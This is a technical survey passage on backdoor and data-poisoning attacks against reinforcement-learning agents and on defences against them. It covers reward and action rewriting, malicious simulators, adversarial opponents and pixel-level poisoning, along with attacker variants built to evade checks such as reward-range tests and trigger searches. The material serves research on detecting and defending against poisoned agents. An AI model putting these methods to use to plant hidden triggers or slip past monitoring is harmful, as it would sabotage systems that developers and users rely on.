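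The fixed label used in attacks on classifiers did not carry over to reinforcement learning. A label specifies the correct output regardless of what happens next, but an agent weighs each reward against all the rewards it expects later, so the same +1 can determine its action in one state and barely affect it in another.

A wrong classification does its damage at once, but an agent can often correct a single wrong action on the next step. Serious harm may require the trigger to stay in place, and it depends on what the target action does in that situation. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A backdoored agent scored 244 without the trigger. When the trigger made it fire the main engine continuously, it crashed and scored −883, compared with −175 for an agent acting at random.

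### Where a fixed reward fails

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that no fixed pair of rewards, +c for the target action and −c for anything else, works in every environment. They constructed one environment in which the agent doesn't learn the backdoor and another in which the backdoor spoils its ordinary behaviour.

In the first, the agent observes the trigger in its starting state. The target action earns c and nothing afterwards. The other action costs c but leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent earns c on every later step. The paper's appendix calculates the returns as follows:

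- target action: c
- other action: c/(1 − γ) − c

The other action is better whenever γ is above 1/2. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is worth 9 and the target action only 1. A larger c doesn't help, because it multiplies both returns equally. The formula seems to contain a small error, since it counts the first reward in "Survive" at full value. Discounting that reward, as the second proof does, gives 8 instead of 9 and raises the threshold to 2/3, but the conclusion is the same.

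The second environment has a fast and a slow route to a finish worth c. The fast route passes through one state on the way and the slow route through two. The attacker adds the trigger to each of these states with probability β, and an agent that has learned the backdoor collects c whenever that happens. From an untriggered start, the returns are:

- fast route: γβc + γ²c
- slow route: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

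With poison, the slow route is worth more than the fast one if γ is greater than 1 − β. Take c = 1, γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1. Without poison, the fast route is worth 0.90 and the slow one 0.86. With poison, the fast route is worth 1.00 and the slow one 1.04, so the agent learns to take the slow route, where it is more likely to meet the trigger. The agent's owner could notice the lower performance without seeing the trigger.

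A 10% poisoning rate is high. At 0.5%, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.995 if the bonus is no larger than the reward for finishing. A larger bonus lowers that threshold. If finishing is worth R, the slow route has the higher return when βc is greater than (1 − γ)R. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% and an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, any bonus more than twice R is enough.

Rathbun and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they tested the weaker form of TrojDRL on a car-racing game. With c = 5, the attack succeeded 18.1% of the time and the agent earned 96.2% of a clean agent's return. With c = 10, success rose to 73.0%, but the agent earned only 26.6% of a clean agent's return. These are averages of three training runs that differed greatly, so the exact figures are uncertain.

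### Cancelling the future

The remedy in *SleeperNets* is to adjust the reward in each triggered state so that later events no longer matter:

reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × V(next state)

V stands for value. The agent will still go on to the next state and collect its discounted value, so the two terms cancel. If π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, the value of a triggered state is

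V = Σ π(a) × [ (1 if a is the target action, otherwise 0) − γV(next) + γV(next) ] = π(target action)

The agent therefore does best by taking the target action every time, which gives the state a value of 1. In the first environment, with c = 1 and γ = 0.9, "Survive" is worth 10. The other action now earns 0 − 9 = −9, followed by a future worth 9, for a total of 0, while the target action earns 1.

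A second adjustment protects the agent's ordinary behaviour. The attacker changes the reward on the step before a triggered state, so that reaching that state is worth exactly as much as reaching the same state without the trigger. The slow route then gains nothing from passing through an extra state. Rathbun and colleagues proved that with both adjustments, the best policy under poisoned training always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is also the best policy for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that training finds the best policy, which real training can only approximate.

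The attacker doesn't know the true values, but can estimate them after an episode ends by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each step. The attacker then picks some steps at random, adds the trigger to the stored observations and rewrites the rewards before the agent learns from the episode. In TrojDRL, the attacker has to make these decisions while the episode is still running.

Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the computer where the agent trains and can read and change the agent's stored experience. The attacker doesn't need to change the agent's actions or the training algorithm. Someone who can only add pictures to a public dataset could not carry out this attack.

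### Results in six simulated environments

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with the weaker form of TrojDRL. They measured success by adding the trigger to every observation in an ordinary episode and calculating how likely the agent was to take the target action. Return is a percentage of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%.

| Environment | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.): success | Return | TrojDRL: success | Return |
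|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Robot car avoiding obstacles | 0.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Merging on a highway | 0.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |

The paper's introduction gives the poisoning rates as below 0.05%, but the limit on poisoning was that low in only three of the six environments. The attacker paused whenever the success rate reached 100%, so the actual poisoning rate could be lower than the limit. It fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task.

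TrojDRL almost matches SleeperNets on the two Atari games, so the choice of games explains much of TrojDRL's early success. The trigger in the trading task should be easy for a network to learn, because it was an extra yes-or-no input that Rathbun and colleagues added to the data and set to "yes" only in poisoned states.

The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets because the table shows each attack's best result, out of six combinations of settings for SleeperNets in most environments and two for TrojDRL. A third attack, BadRL, poisons only states where the target action would do the most harm. It succeeded 0.2% of the time in the highway task, where such states are rare and the attack therefore added little poison.

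Further tests show that cancelling future value explains only part of SleeperNets' advantage over TrojDRL. It was essential in the car-racing game, where SleeperNets succeeded less than 24% of the time without it. But in the highway task with c = 40, SleeperNets reached 100% even with the cancelling term in triggered states switched off, while TrojDRL reached 57.2% with the same c. The two attacks still differed in the adjustment to the preceding reward and in their timing. Under TrojDRL, the agent acts on the triggered picture during training, so it starts to merge into other cars as it learns the backdoor. Under SleeperNets, the agent acts on clean pictures, and the attacker edits the record afterwards.

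### Keeping rewards within their normal range

Altered rewards that cancel out the value of future rewards can be easy to spot. In Q\*bert, ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple check for values outside the normal range would catch them. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attacker's bonus.

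If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can give the target action a reward of at most 1. If the other action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, its discounted return is 9 at γ = 0.9. Forcing the agent to try the target action more often doesn't change this comparison.

Rathbun and colleagues instead falsify the agent's recorded actions. The attacker finds a step at which the agent acted well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action led to the good outcome. In the example, training credits the target action with the bonus of 1 and future rewards worth 9, for a total of 10. A falsified action is perhaps the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to a wrong label, although it works only because the outcome attached to it is good.

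The table gives attack success rates with all three attacks restricted to the normal range of rewards.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Adversarial Inception | SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.) | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car avoiding obstacles | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
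| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging on a highway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The older attacks gave erratic results under these limits. In Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 45.9% of the time with a third as much poison, so its 0.0% is not a reliable measure of its strength. The new attack improved steadily with more poison. It depended on falsifying the actions, and in the network-defence task its success rate fell below 5% when Rathbun and colleagues left that step out.

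### Poisoned datasets of past experience

Some developers use offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent entirely from a dataset of states, actions and rewards, and rely on a dataset that someone else recorded. An attacker who poisons this dataset is in much the same position as one who poisons a public image collection. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked such datasets in *BAFFLE* without access to the environment or the training process.

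Gong and colleagues wanted the agent to fail whenever it observed the trigger, so they needed a harmful action for each state. Low-reward actions in the dataset were a poor guide, because the data usually came from a reasonably competent agent. They therefore trained another agent on the same data to earn as little reward as possible and noted which actions it took. They then added the trigger to some of the recorded states, replaced the recorded actions with these harmful ones, and assigned them a reward higher than 75% of those in the dataset, which was attractive but within the normal range.

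They altered 10% of the data for three simulated walking or hopping robots and one simulated car, far more than the online attacks needed to alter on Atari. They then trained agents with nine algorithms. The agents' performance without the trigger fell by an average of 3.4%. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, their returns fell by 47.4% to 64.7%, depending on the task.

The trigger did more damage when it appeared on consecutive steps than when it was spread across an episode. In a 1,000-step episode, showing it on every tenth step, about 100 times in all, reduced the hopping robot's return by 45.8%, while showing it on 20 steps in a row reduced the return by 63.2%. The other two robots showed the same pattern. An agent can evidently recover better from many isolated mistakes than from a short run of them.

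One of the nine algorithms, behavioural cloning, imitates the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Its average return with the hopping robot still fell from 3,544 to 699 when the trigger appeared for 20 steps, so the altered reward can't have caused the drop. For this algorithm, the recorded action serves as a label, and the attack is close to BadNets.

### Retests on finished agents and a real robot

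Two studies from 2026 found much lower success rates outside the original conditions. Ma and colleagues tested TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and a newer attack on nine simulated tasks, poisoning at most 0.4% of the data. When the attacker added the backdoor to an already trained agent, the success rate on the three robot tasks was 17.8%. The robots' actions are continuous, so an attack counted as successful only if the action came within a small distance of the target. Ma and colleagues also kept the settings for SleeperNets fixed, although its inventors had found that some environments needed careful tuning.

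The success rate also depended on the training method, rising to 32.6% with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that favours network weights whose performance barely changes when they shift slightly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the technique makes the backdoor more stable too.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained agents in simulation with 5% of the steps poisoned, then ran them on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner that measured distances. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor that was visible to the camera but did not change the scanner's readings. The table gives attack success rates for two training algorithms.

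| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.) | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| Huang et al. | 83.5% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the scanner, because the same patch appears with different distance readings each time. Their own attack trains the agent on many variations of the patch, and its success with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when they used a single fixed patch. But varied patches also prepare the agent for changes in how the camera sees the floor, so this test doesn't isolate the scanner's effect. Their attack also includes a separate training step that pushes the policy directly towards the target action, which gives it an advantage over the others. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can only alter the training data, and such an attacker could not add that step.

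## Reinforcement learning poison that leaves rewards or actions unaltered

SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.) and BAFFLE rewrite parts of an agent's training record, so someone who knows the task could find rewards or actions that look wrong. A clean-label attack should survive that kind of check. But an agent's record has no single label, so "clean" can mean at least three things:

- The attacker leaves the recorded actions alone.
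- The attacker leaves the rewards alone.
- The trigger is something that the environment can produce by itself.

### Unaltered actions: poisoning an expert's demonstrations

Behavioural cloning imitates an expert's recorded actions, treating each action as a label for what the expert observed, so clean-label attacks on images carry over directly. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) carried out what they believe is the first clean-label attack on behavioural cloning.

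Kalra and colleagues used one task, a car-racing game in which the policy receives a 96-by-96-pixel picture and chooses among five actions: gas, brake, left, right and nothing. A trained agent served as the expert. They pasted a 3-by-3-pixel red patch in the corner of some frames whose recorded action was already "gas", changed nothing else, and trained a small convolutional network.

The table shows the results with the patch on 5% of the gas frames. The patched frames were 2.31% of the whole dataset, so gas frames made up nearly half of it.

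| Patch | Triggered frames on which the policy chose gas | Average reward without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 841 |
| Red | 96.5% | 839 |
| Fixed random noise | 80.4% | 837 |

The 30.8% is roughly how often a clean policy chooses gas anyway. Unlike the usual attack success rate, this measure includes frames where gas is the right action. The noise patch became as effective as the red one when added to 20% to 25% of the gas frames.

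Kalra and colleagues tried patch widths from 1 to 96 pixels, and the policy's response to the trigger levelled off at about 5 pixels. The reward stayed close to normal until they had poisoned 70% to 80% of the gas frames, then collapsed at 100%. They attribute the collapse to unstable training. Turner and colleagues' images suggest a simpler explanation, that a policy trained only on gas frames with the patch learns to accelerate only when it sees the patch.

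By contrast, plain stamping mostly failed on CIFAR-10. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the network being able to predict the label without the trigger. A driving network often does need the trigger, because both "gas" and "nothing" are reasonable on many stretches of road and the patch helps to predict which one the expert chose. Kalra and colleagues similarly suggest that the patch determines the action in frames where the policy would otherwise be uncertain.

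They didn't test this directly, and the two experiments differ in other ways. The "gas" action made up nearly half of the driving data, while each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of its dataset. A bright red patch may also be easier to learn than a black-and-white square. Poisoning only the frames where a clean policy already gives "gas" a high probability would help separate these explanations.

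Making the car accelerate did little harm by itself. When Kalra and colleagues showed the red patch at 100 random moments, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. They then picked moments at which the policy was almost certain of some action other than gas, using the entropy of its output:

entropy = −Σ π(a) × log π(a)

Entropy is 0 when the policy is certain of one action. The limit is 0.005, which means the policy gives a single action a probability of at least about 99.94%. The paper's conclusion describes these as moments of high uncertainty, which is the opposite of what its method selects. With the same budget of 100 triggers, the average reward fell to −4,732 with the red patch, and from 858 to 577 with the noise patch. The standard error of the red-patch average is 1,179 over 100 episodes, so scores varied widely and the average is a poor guide to a typical episode.

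Other attacks on demonstrations do change the actions. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), the attacker adds a trigger word to a robot's written instructions and replaces the expert's movements with one fixed arm position, which makes it a dirty-label attack.

### Unaltered rewards: a malicious simulator

Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's code computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, describes an attacker who writes the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. Their attack, Daze, relies on random actions performing poorly in almost every task.

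The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. What it does next depends on the agent's action:

- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
- If the agent takes any other action, the simulator executes random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses. It also marks the observations during this period, for example with noise, so that the agent can learn to recognise it.

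The number of random steps depends on how far the agent's action was from the target:

random steps = k × error, rounded up

In games with a fixed list of actions, the error is 1 for every action except the target. For robots, it is the largest difference between any part of the action and the corresponding part of the target. Rathbun and colleagues usually set k to 8, so an error of 0.5 leads to four random steps. If each part of an action lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible error is 2, which leads to 16 random steps.

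Suppose a state is worth 10 to an agent that acts well, and eight random steps reduce this to 6. The target action then keeps the value at about 10, while any other action gives 6, so the agent learns the target action. The developer's code still computes every reward correctly from what happened in the simulator.

Rathbun and colleagues assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. They prove that every policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and is also optimal for the original task. The second result follows from the first, because an agent that always takes the target action avoids the random steps and so in effect trains on the original task. The working version of the attack differs slightly from the one in the proofs, because returning the same state uses up a time step and so gives the target action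 some disadvantage.

The table gives attack success rates for robot tasks with the trigger on 1% of the steps. An attack succeeded if every part of the action was within 0.2 of the target.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets (Rathbun et al.) | Return with Daze, no trigger | Return of a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
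| Reacher (moving an arm) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball on a plate | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

Daze was the only attack that worked on all five tasks, but the comparison somewhat favored it. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for fixed lists of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. The 1% also understates how much of the training Daze changed, because the random periods took up 0.2% to 2.3% of all steps. In the first three tasks, the trigger was an extra number added to the observation, which is easy to learn. On four Atari games, where the older attacks needed no adapting, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time and SleeperNets 100%.

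Further tests on Hopper support the explanation that the agent learns the backdoor from the random steps. When Rathbun and colleagues raised k from 1 to 8, the success rate rose from 40.3% to 92.4%. Showing the trigger more often did not reliably help. With k at 4, raising the share of triggered steps from 0.5% to 2% lowered the success rate from 89.3% to 55.0%.

The rewards are unaltered, but during the random periods the recorded action is not the one that the simulator executed. The trigger also appears in the training observations.

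### Real robots and sensors the attacker can't reach

For the last two tasks in the table, Rathbun and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on real robots with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling. In one task, a robot was supposed to wait for another to clear an intersection. It began to stop, but when the foam came into view, it drove on and hit the other robot. In the other task, a robot carrying a ball on a plate turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

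The success rates for these two tasks come from simulation, although the paper's table lists them under "Real World Environments". The hardware evidence consists of videos and recorded speeds from a few runs, so it shows that the backdoor can still work on a real robot but not how often it does.

These robots had only one kind of sensor. The robot that Huang and colleagues attacked also had a laser scanner, which their floor patch doesn't affect.

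With PPO, their full attack succeeded 83.5% of the time. Using a single fixed patch roughly halved that, and two other changes also weakened the attack:

- Without random changes to the patch's size, angle and lighting during training, success fell to 56.7%.
- When Huang and colleagues poisoned random steps instead of those with the largest advantages (positive or negative), it fell to 51.6%.

Poisoning 15% of the steps instead of 5% raised the success rate only slightly, to 89.4%, but reduced how often the robot reached its goal without the trigger from 89.1% of trials to 81.6%. Rathbun and colleagues had also varied their trigger's position and size in simulation, so both studies relied on variation to handle the differences between simulated and real cameras.

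Huang and colleagues leave the rewards alone, but this isn't a clean-label attack, because their separate training step works much like a wrong label.

### An opponent that plays by the rules

An attacker can also poison training without falsifying anything. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who trains an agent for a two-player game against a downloaded opponent. The attacker supplies the opponent and influences training only through the opponent's moves, all of which are legal.

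The opponent normally plays to win, but occasionally it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. If the learner then takes the sequence of actions the attacker wants, the opponent deliberately loses until the learner has gained a set amount of reward. The observations, actions and rewards are all genuine, and the learner comes to associate that sequence with winning.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, with a 3% chance of starting the trigger. The success rate ranged from 31.4% to 91.3% and was higher in every comparison for networks with a memory (LSTMs) than for purely convolutional ones, which fits the delay between the response and the reward. In the most successful test, on Boxing, the agent's average score fell from 82.6 without the trigger to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger.

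Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to notice because the training statistics look plausible. But training against an opponent that sometimes gives up can make the agent play worse. In Pong, a convolutional agent trained this way scored 15.3 without the trigger, while a clean agent scored 18.9.

### Natural triggers

In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) use "in-distribution" triggers, which are patterns the environment can produce without tampering, unlike red patches or foam shapes. In Breakout, for example, the trigger could be a particular combination of ball position, speed and direction.

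Their main test is a grid world in which an agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger occurs when this line meets the river to form a cross or a T. Whenever the agent sees that shape, the attacker changes the reward so that the agent earns it only by stepping into one of the shape's lava squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

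In a second test, four agents had to surround a fleeing one. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one of the pursuers, rewarding it when it was one step away from completing the capture and penalising it for finishing, and it learned to stop just short. That position is the trigger, but almost every successful capture passes through it, so the trigger would appear in ordinary play and the owner would see an agent that rarely completes a capture. Ashcraft and Karra report no score for the agent when the trigger is absent.

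Natural triggers in general have this problem. A common pattern sets off the backdoor during the owner's tests, so the attacker needs a pattern that is possible but rare. The proofs for SleeperNets and Daze also don't cover natural triggers, because they assume that the trigger never occurs in the ordinary environment.

Only the trigger is clean in these experiments, because the attacker still alters the rewards, as in TrojDRL. Ashcraft and Karra expected natural triggers to be harder to detect but did not test this. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) later found that a missing tile in Breakout's wall got past one published defence. That trigger looks natural, but the game's rules never produce it, so it doesn't quite meet Ashcraft and Karra's definition.

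### Execute Order 66: gradient matching for agents

In the attacks described so far, the trigger appears during training. *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by adapting gradient matching, the method behind Sleeper Agent (Souri et al.). The attack slightly changes the pixels of some training observations, so that a training step on them also makes the agent more likely to take the target action when it meets the trigger. It does not change the agent's actions or rewards.

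In the first version, the trigger is one game screen that the agent doesn't encounter in training. On Breakout, changing pixel values by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 was enough to induce any of the four actions. This was an easy test, because clean agents had no clear preference at that screen. Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, was harder. Clean agents chose to move up and right while firing 72% of the time, and Foley and colleagues had to poison 25% of the observations. The table shows the average probability of the target action at the chosen screen.

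| Target action | Pixel changes up to 1 | Pixel changes up to 8 | Game score with changes up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.4% | 92.5% | 948 |
| Down | 30.1% | 65.6% | 858 |
| Up and right | 76.3% | 88.0% | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 78.6% | 85.3% | 842 |

Clean agents scored 1,696 on average, so the stronger attack roughly halved the score for three of the four actions. The exception was the action most like the one clean agents preferred. An owner who knew what score to expect would probably notice such a drop. The paper's conclusion describes the attack as needing a very small fraction of the training data, which doesn't fit the 25% used on Seaquest.

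The second version is an ordinary backdoor. Its trigger is a faint watermark of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen, meant to work in any state. On Breakout, with 5% of observations poisoned and pixel changes of up to 8, agents gave the target action an average probability of 97% to 99.5% across 1,024 screens with the watermark. Foley and colleagues don't report how clean agents react to the watermark. But the same watermark produced four different actions, depending on the poison, so its effect on a clean agent can't explain the results.

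The attacker needs access to the agent's weights throughout training, because the training algorithm discards old observations as the policy changes and each new batch of poison has to be calculated from the current weights. When Foley and colleagues calculated the poison on a separate Breakout agent instead, the victim never took the target action, even with every training observation poisoned.

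They suggest that the two agents started from different random weights and were at different stages of training. Sleeper Agent's poison, by contrast, kept some of its effect on unfamiliar networks. This may be because image classifiers train on the same fixed dataset, while each agent generates its own experience as it learns.

### The nearest counterpart of a hidden trigger

A reinforcement learning counterpart of Saha and colleagues' attack would have to keep the trigger out of the training data and leave the actions and rewards correct.

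| Attack | Actions correct | Rewards correct | Trigger absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra et al. | Yes | No rewards used | No |
| Daze (Rathbun et al.) | No, the simulator overrides some | Yes | No |
| Huang et al. | No, extra training supplies the target action | Yes | No |
| Liu et al. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ashcraft and Karra | Yes | No | No |
| Foley et al. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Execute Order 66* doesn't state the last "yes" outright, but it follows from the method, in which the watermark enters only the attacker's own calculations. This makes the attack the nearest counterpart to Saha and colleagues', though not a true one, because it requires more access. Foley and colleagues' attacker has to read the agent's weights and alter its observations while it learns, whereas Saha and colleagues' attacker makes the poisoned images once, using a public network, and needs no access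 to the victim's training. None of these six attacks combines a hidden trigger with the limited access that makes Saha and colleagues' attack practical.

Behavioural cloning on top of a frozen, publicly available image network would be closer to the setup Saha and colleagues used. An attacker could then, in principle, alter "gas" frames so that their features match those of other frames with the trigger. But Kalra and colleagues tested only visible patches and trained their network from scratch.

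## Defending a reinforcement learning policy

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for odd examples within each class of a fixed, labelled training set. Reinforcement learning often has neither labels nor a fixed training set, and someone who downloads a finished policy usually gets none of the agent's training experience. Neural Cleanse needs only the finished model and some clean inputs, but it searches for a small patch, whereas an agent's trigger can be a sequence of events, such as an opponent's moves. The harm may also come long after the trigger has gone.

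Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this delay with a toy problem. An agent can go left, which pays nothing at first and then 1 on every later step, or right, which pays 1 at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ, the returns are:

- left: γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)
- right: 1

If γ is 0.99, going left has a discounted return of 99 and going right has a discounted return of 1. The attacker shows the trigger once, at the start, and the backdoored policy goes right. That action lowers the agent's return from 99 to 1, but a monitor that checked only the immediate reward would record an improvement from 0 to 1.

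### Projecting observations on a safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues designed their defence for a user who can't afford to retrain a downloaded policy but can run it for a while in a place free of triggers. The buyer of a self-driving car, for example, could test it for a few days in an enclosed facility. The defence has four steps:

1. Run the policy in the trusted environment for n episodes and record one observation from each, as a list of numbers.
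2. Find the directions in which these observations vary, and rank them by the amount of variation.
3. Keep the top d directions, which form the "safe subspace".
4. During use, project every observation on the safe subspace before the policy receives it.

projected observation = Σ (uᵢ · observation) × uᵢ, summed over the d directions uᵢ

Suppose an observation has two numbers, and the second is always 0 in clean observations. The safe subspace is the line of points (x, 0). If the attacker adds the trigger (0, 5) to the observation (3, 0), an unprotected policy receives (3, 5), but a protected one receives (3, 0).

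Spectral signatures uses nearly the same calculation, but it looks for poison along the direction in which the data varies most, because its data contains the poison. The defence described here uses clean data, so it discards the directions in which that data hardly varies and relies on the trigger lying in them.

### The guarantee and its price

Bharti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the protected policy's return under attack falls short of the best possible return by at most

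L/(1 − γ)² × √(total variance in the discarded directions) + ε

if the number of clean samples is at least

n = C × d × B² × L² × K⁴ × ‖Σ‖² × (D + log(2/δ)) / (gap² × (1 − γ)⁴ × ε²)

Here, ε is the error from a limited sample, and D is the number of values in an observation. L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change when the observation changes slightly. B limits the average size of the observations under attack, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and K describes how often clean observations take extreme values. The gap is the difference in variance between the last direction kept and the first one discarded, and C is a constant.

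Because of the factor (1 − γ)⁴, long horizons require many more samples. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 10 steps to 100. It also raises (1 − γ)⁻⁴ from 10,000 to 100 million, so achieving the same error requires 10,000 times as many samples. But the largest possible return also grows tenfold, so a user who accepts the same error as a share of that return needs only 100 times as many.

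More samples do not reduce the other term. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing unless L times the square root is below 0.01.

The proof also rests on assumptions about the attack and the policy:

- The trigger changes observations only in the discarded directions.
- The policy plays optimally when there is no trigger, and its action probabilities change smoothly.
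- Clean observations have bounded values in the discarded directions, and observations under attack are bounded on average.

Within these limits, the attacker can choose a different trigger at every step, based on everything that has happened so far.

### Atari results and the missing tile

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent observed 32 numbers from the game's memory. The trigger changed an unused number from 0, its constant value in ordinary play, to 255. The agent then walked up to its opponent and did not fight back. In Breakout, the agent observed four frames with 28,224 pixel values in all. The trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square, which made the paddle stop moving.

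The protected policies recovered their ordinary scores in both games, with no more than 24 clean samples in Boxing and 36,864 in Breakout. Boxing is an ideal case, because discarding a number that never varies removes the trigger without losing anything the policy needs. In Breakout, the defender has to keep about 20,000 directions, enough to preserve the parts of the picture that the policy needs but not so many that the trigger can get through.

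The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger made of ordinary observations, as Vyas and colleagues showed with a missing tile in Breakout's wall. Tiles disappear during normal play, so the pixels in that part of the screen vary in the clean samples, and the projection keeps them. The triggered agent's score barely improved for any number of directions they tried.

Two retests of the projection with ordinary patch triggers found different amounts of harm to normal play. The table gives Breakout scores from *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

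| Retest | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | Projection, no trigger | Projection, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 22.9 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 445.3 | 33.1 | 212.2 | 220.7 |

In both retests, the trigger makes little difference once the projection is applied. But in the test by Yu and colleagues, the projection also halves the agent's score when no trigger is present. Chen and colleagues stopped each game after 550 steps, which leaves less time for a slightly damaged picture to lower the agent's score. The projection is also slow. Yu and colleagues needed about 77 minutes to run 1,000 episodes with it and 14 minutes without it.

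### Searching for the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea behind Neural Cleanse to two-player games. It searches for moves by an opponent that make the agent fail, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that changes a model's answers. Its main target was BackdooRL, an attack that trains an agent to imitate two policies. One plays to win, and the other fails as quickly as possible after the opponent makes a certain sequence of moves, 25 steps long by default.

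The defender doesn't know the length of this sequence, and each move consists of 8 continuous numbers for a four-legged "ant" robot or 17 for a humanoid. The agent also takes time to fail. Guo and colleagues therefore train an opponent by reinforcement learning, in episodes with two phases:

- For 10 steps (40 with ants), the opponent moves freely and earns the negative of the agent's reward.
- For the next 50 steps, the opponent stands still while the defender adds up the agent's rewards. The opponent earns a large bonus if the agent does abnormally badly and an equal penalty if it does not.

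For humanoids, "abnormally badly" means falling over. For ants, Guo and colleagues use the outlier test from Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 4 instead of 2, and compare the result with 500 runs against an idle opponent.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of agent. They searched for a trigger from many random seeds, which set the initial conditions, and flagged an agent if any seed found one. They classified every agent correctly. The success rate from a single seed was as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need about 38 independent seeds for a 99% chance of finding the trigger. They also report that three seeds were enough in a separate test, but three can't be enough for agents this hard to trigger.

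Guo and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and made the losing policy fail more slowly, until the search found nothing in 5,000 rounds. The backdoor escaped detection in all four games, but its effectiveness fell by more than 19.6%, and the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail. In three of the games, triggered agents failed only slightly more often than clean ones. They conclude that attackers have little reason to use this version, but accept that a better one may exist.

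Neural Cleanse worked poorly when Yu and colleagues applied it to Atari games. With the trigger present, the defended Breakout agent scored 23.2, lower than the 33.1 it scored without a defence. STRIP, which compares a model's outputs on altered copies of an input, raised the score to 444.6, almost exactly the normal level. Some image defences can therefore protect an agent when the trigger is a patch on a single frame.

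### Monitoring the network's activations

After defeating the projection, Vyas and colleagues turned to the network's internal activations. Activation clustering also uses these, but it needs the poisoned training data, while their method needs only the policy's weights and a trusted environment.

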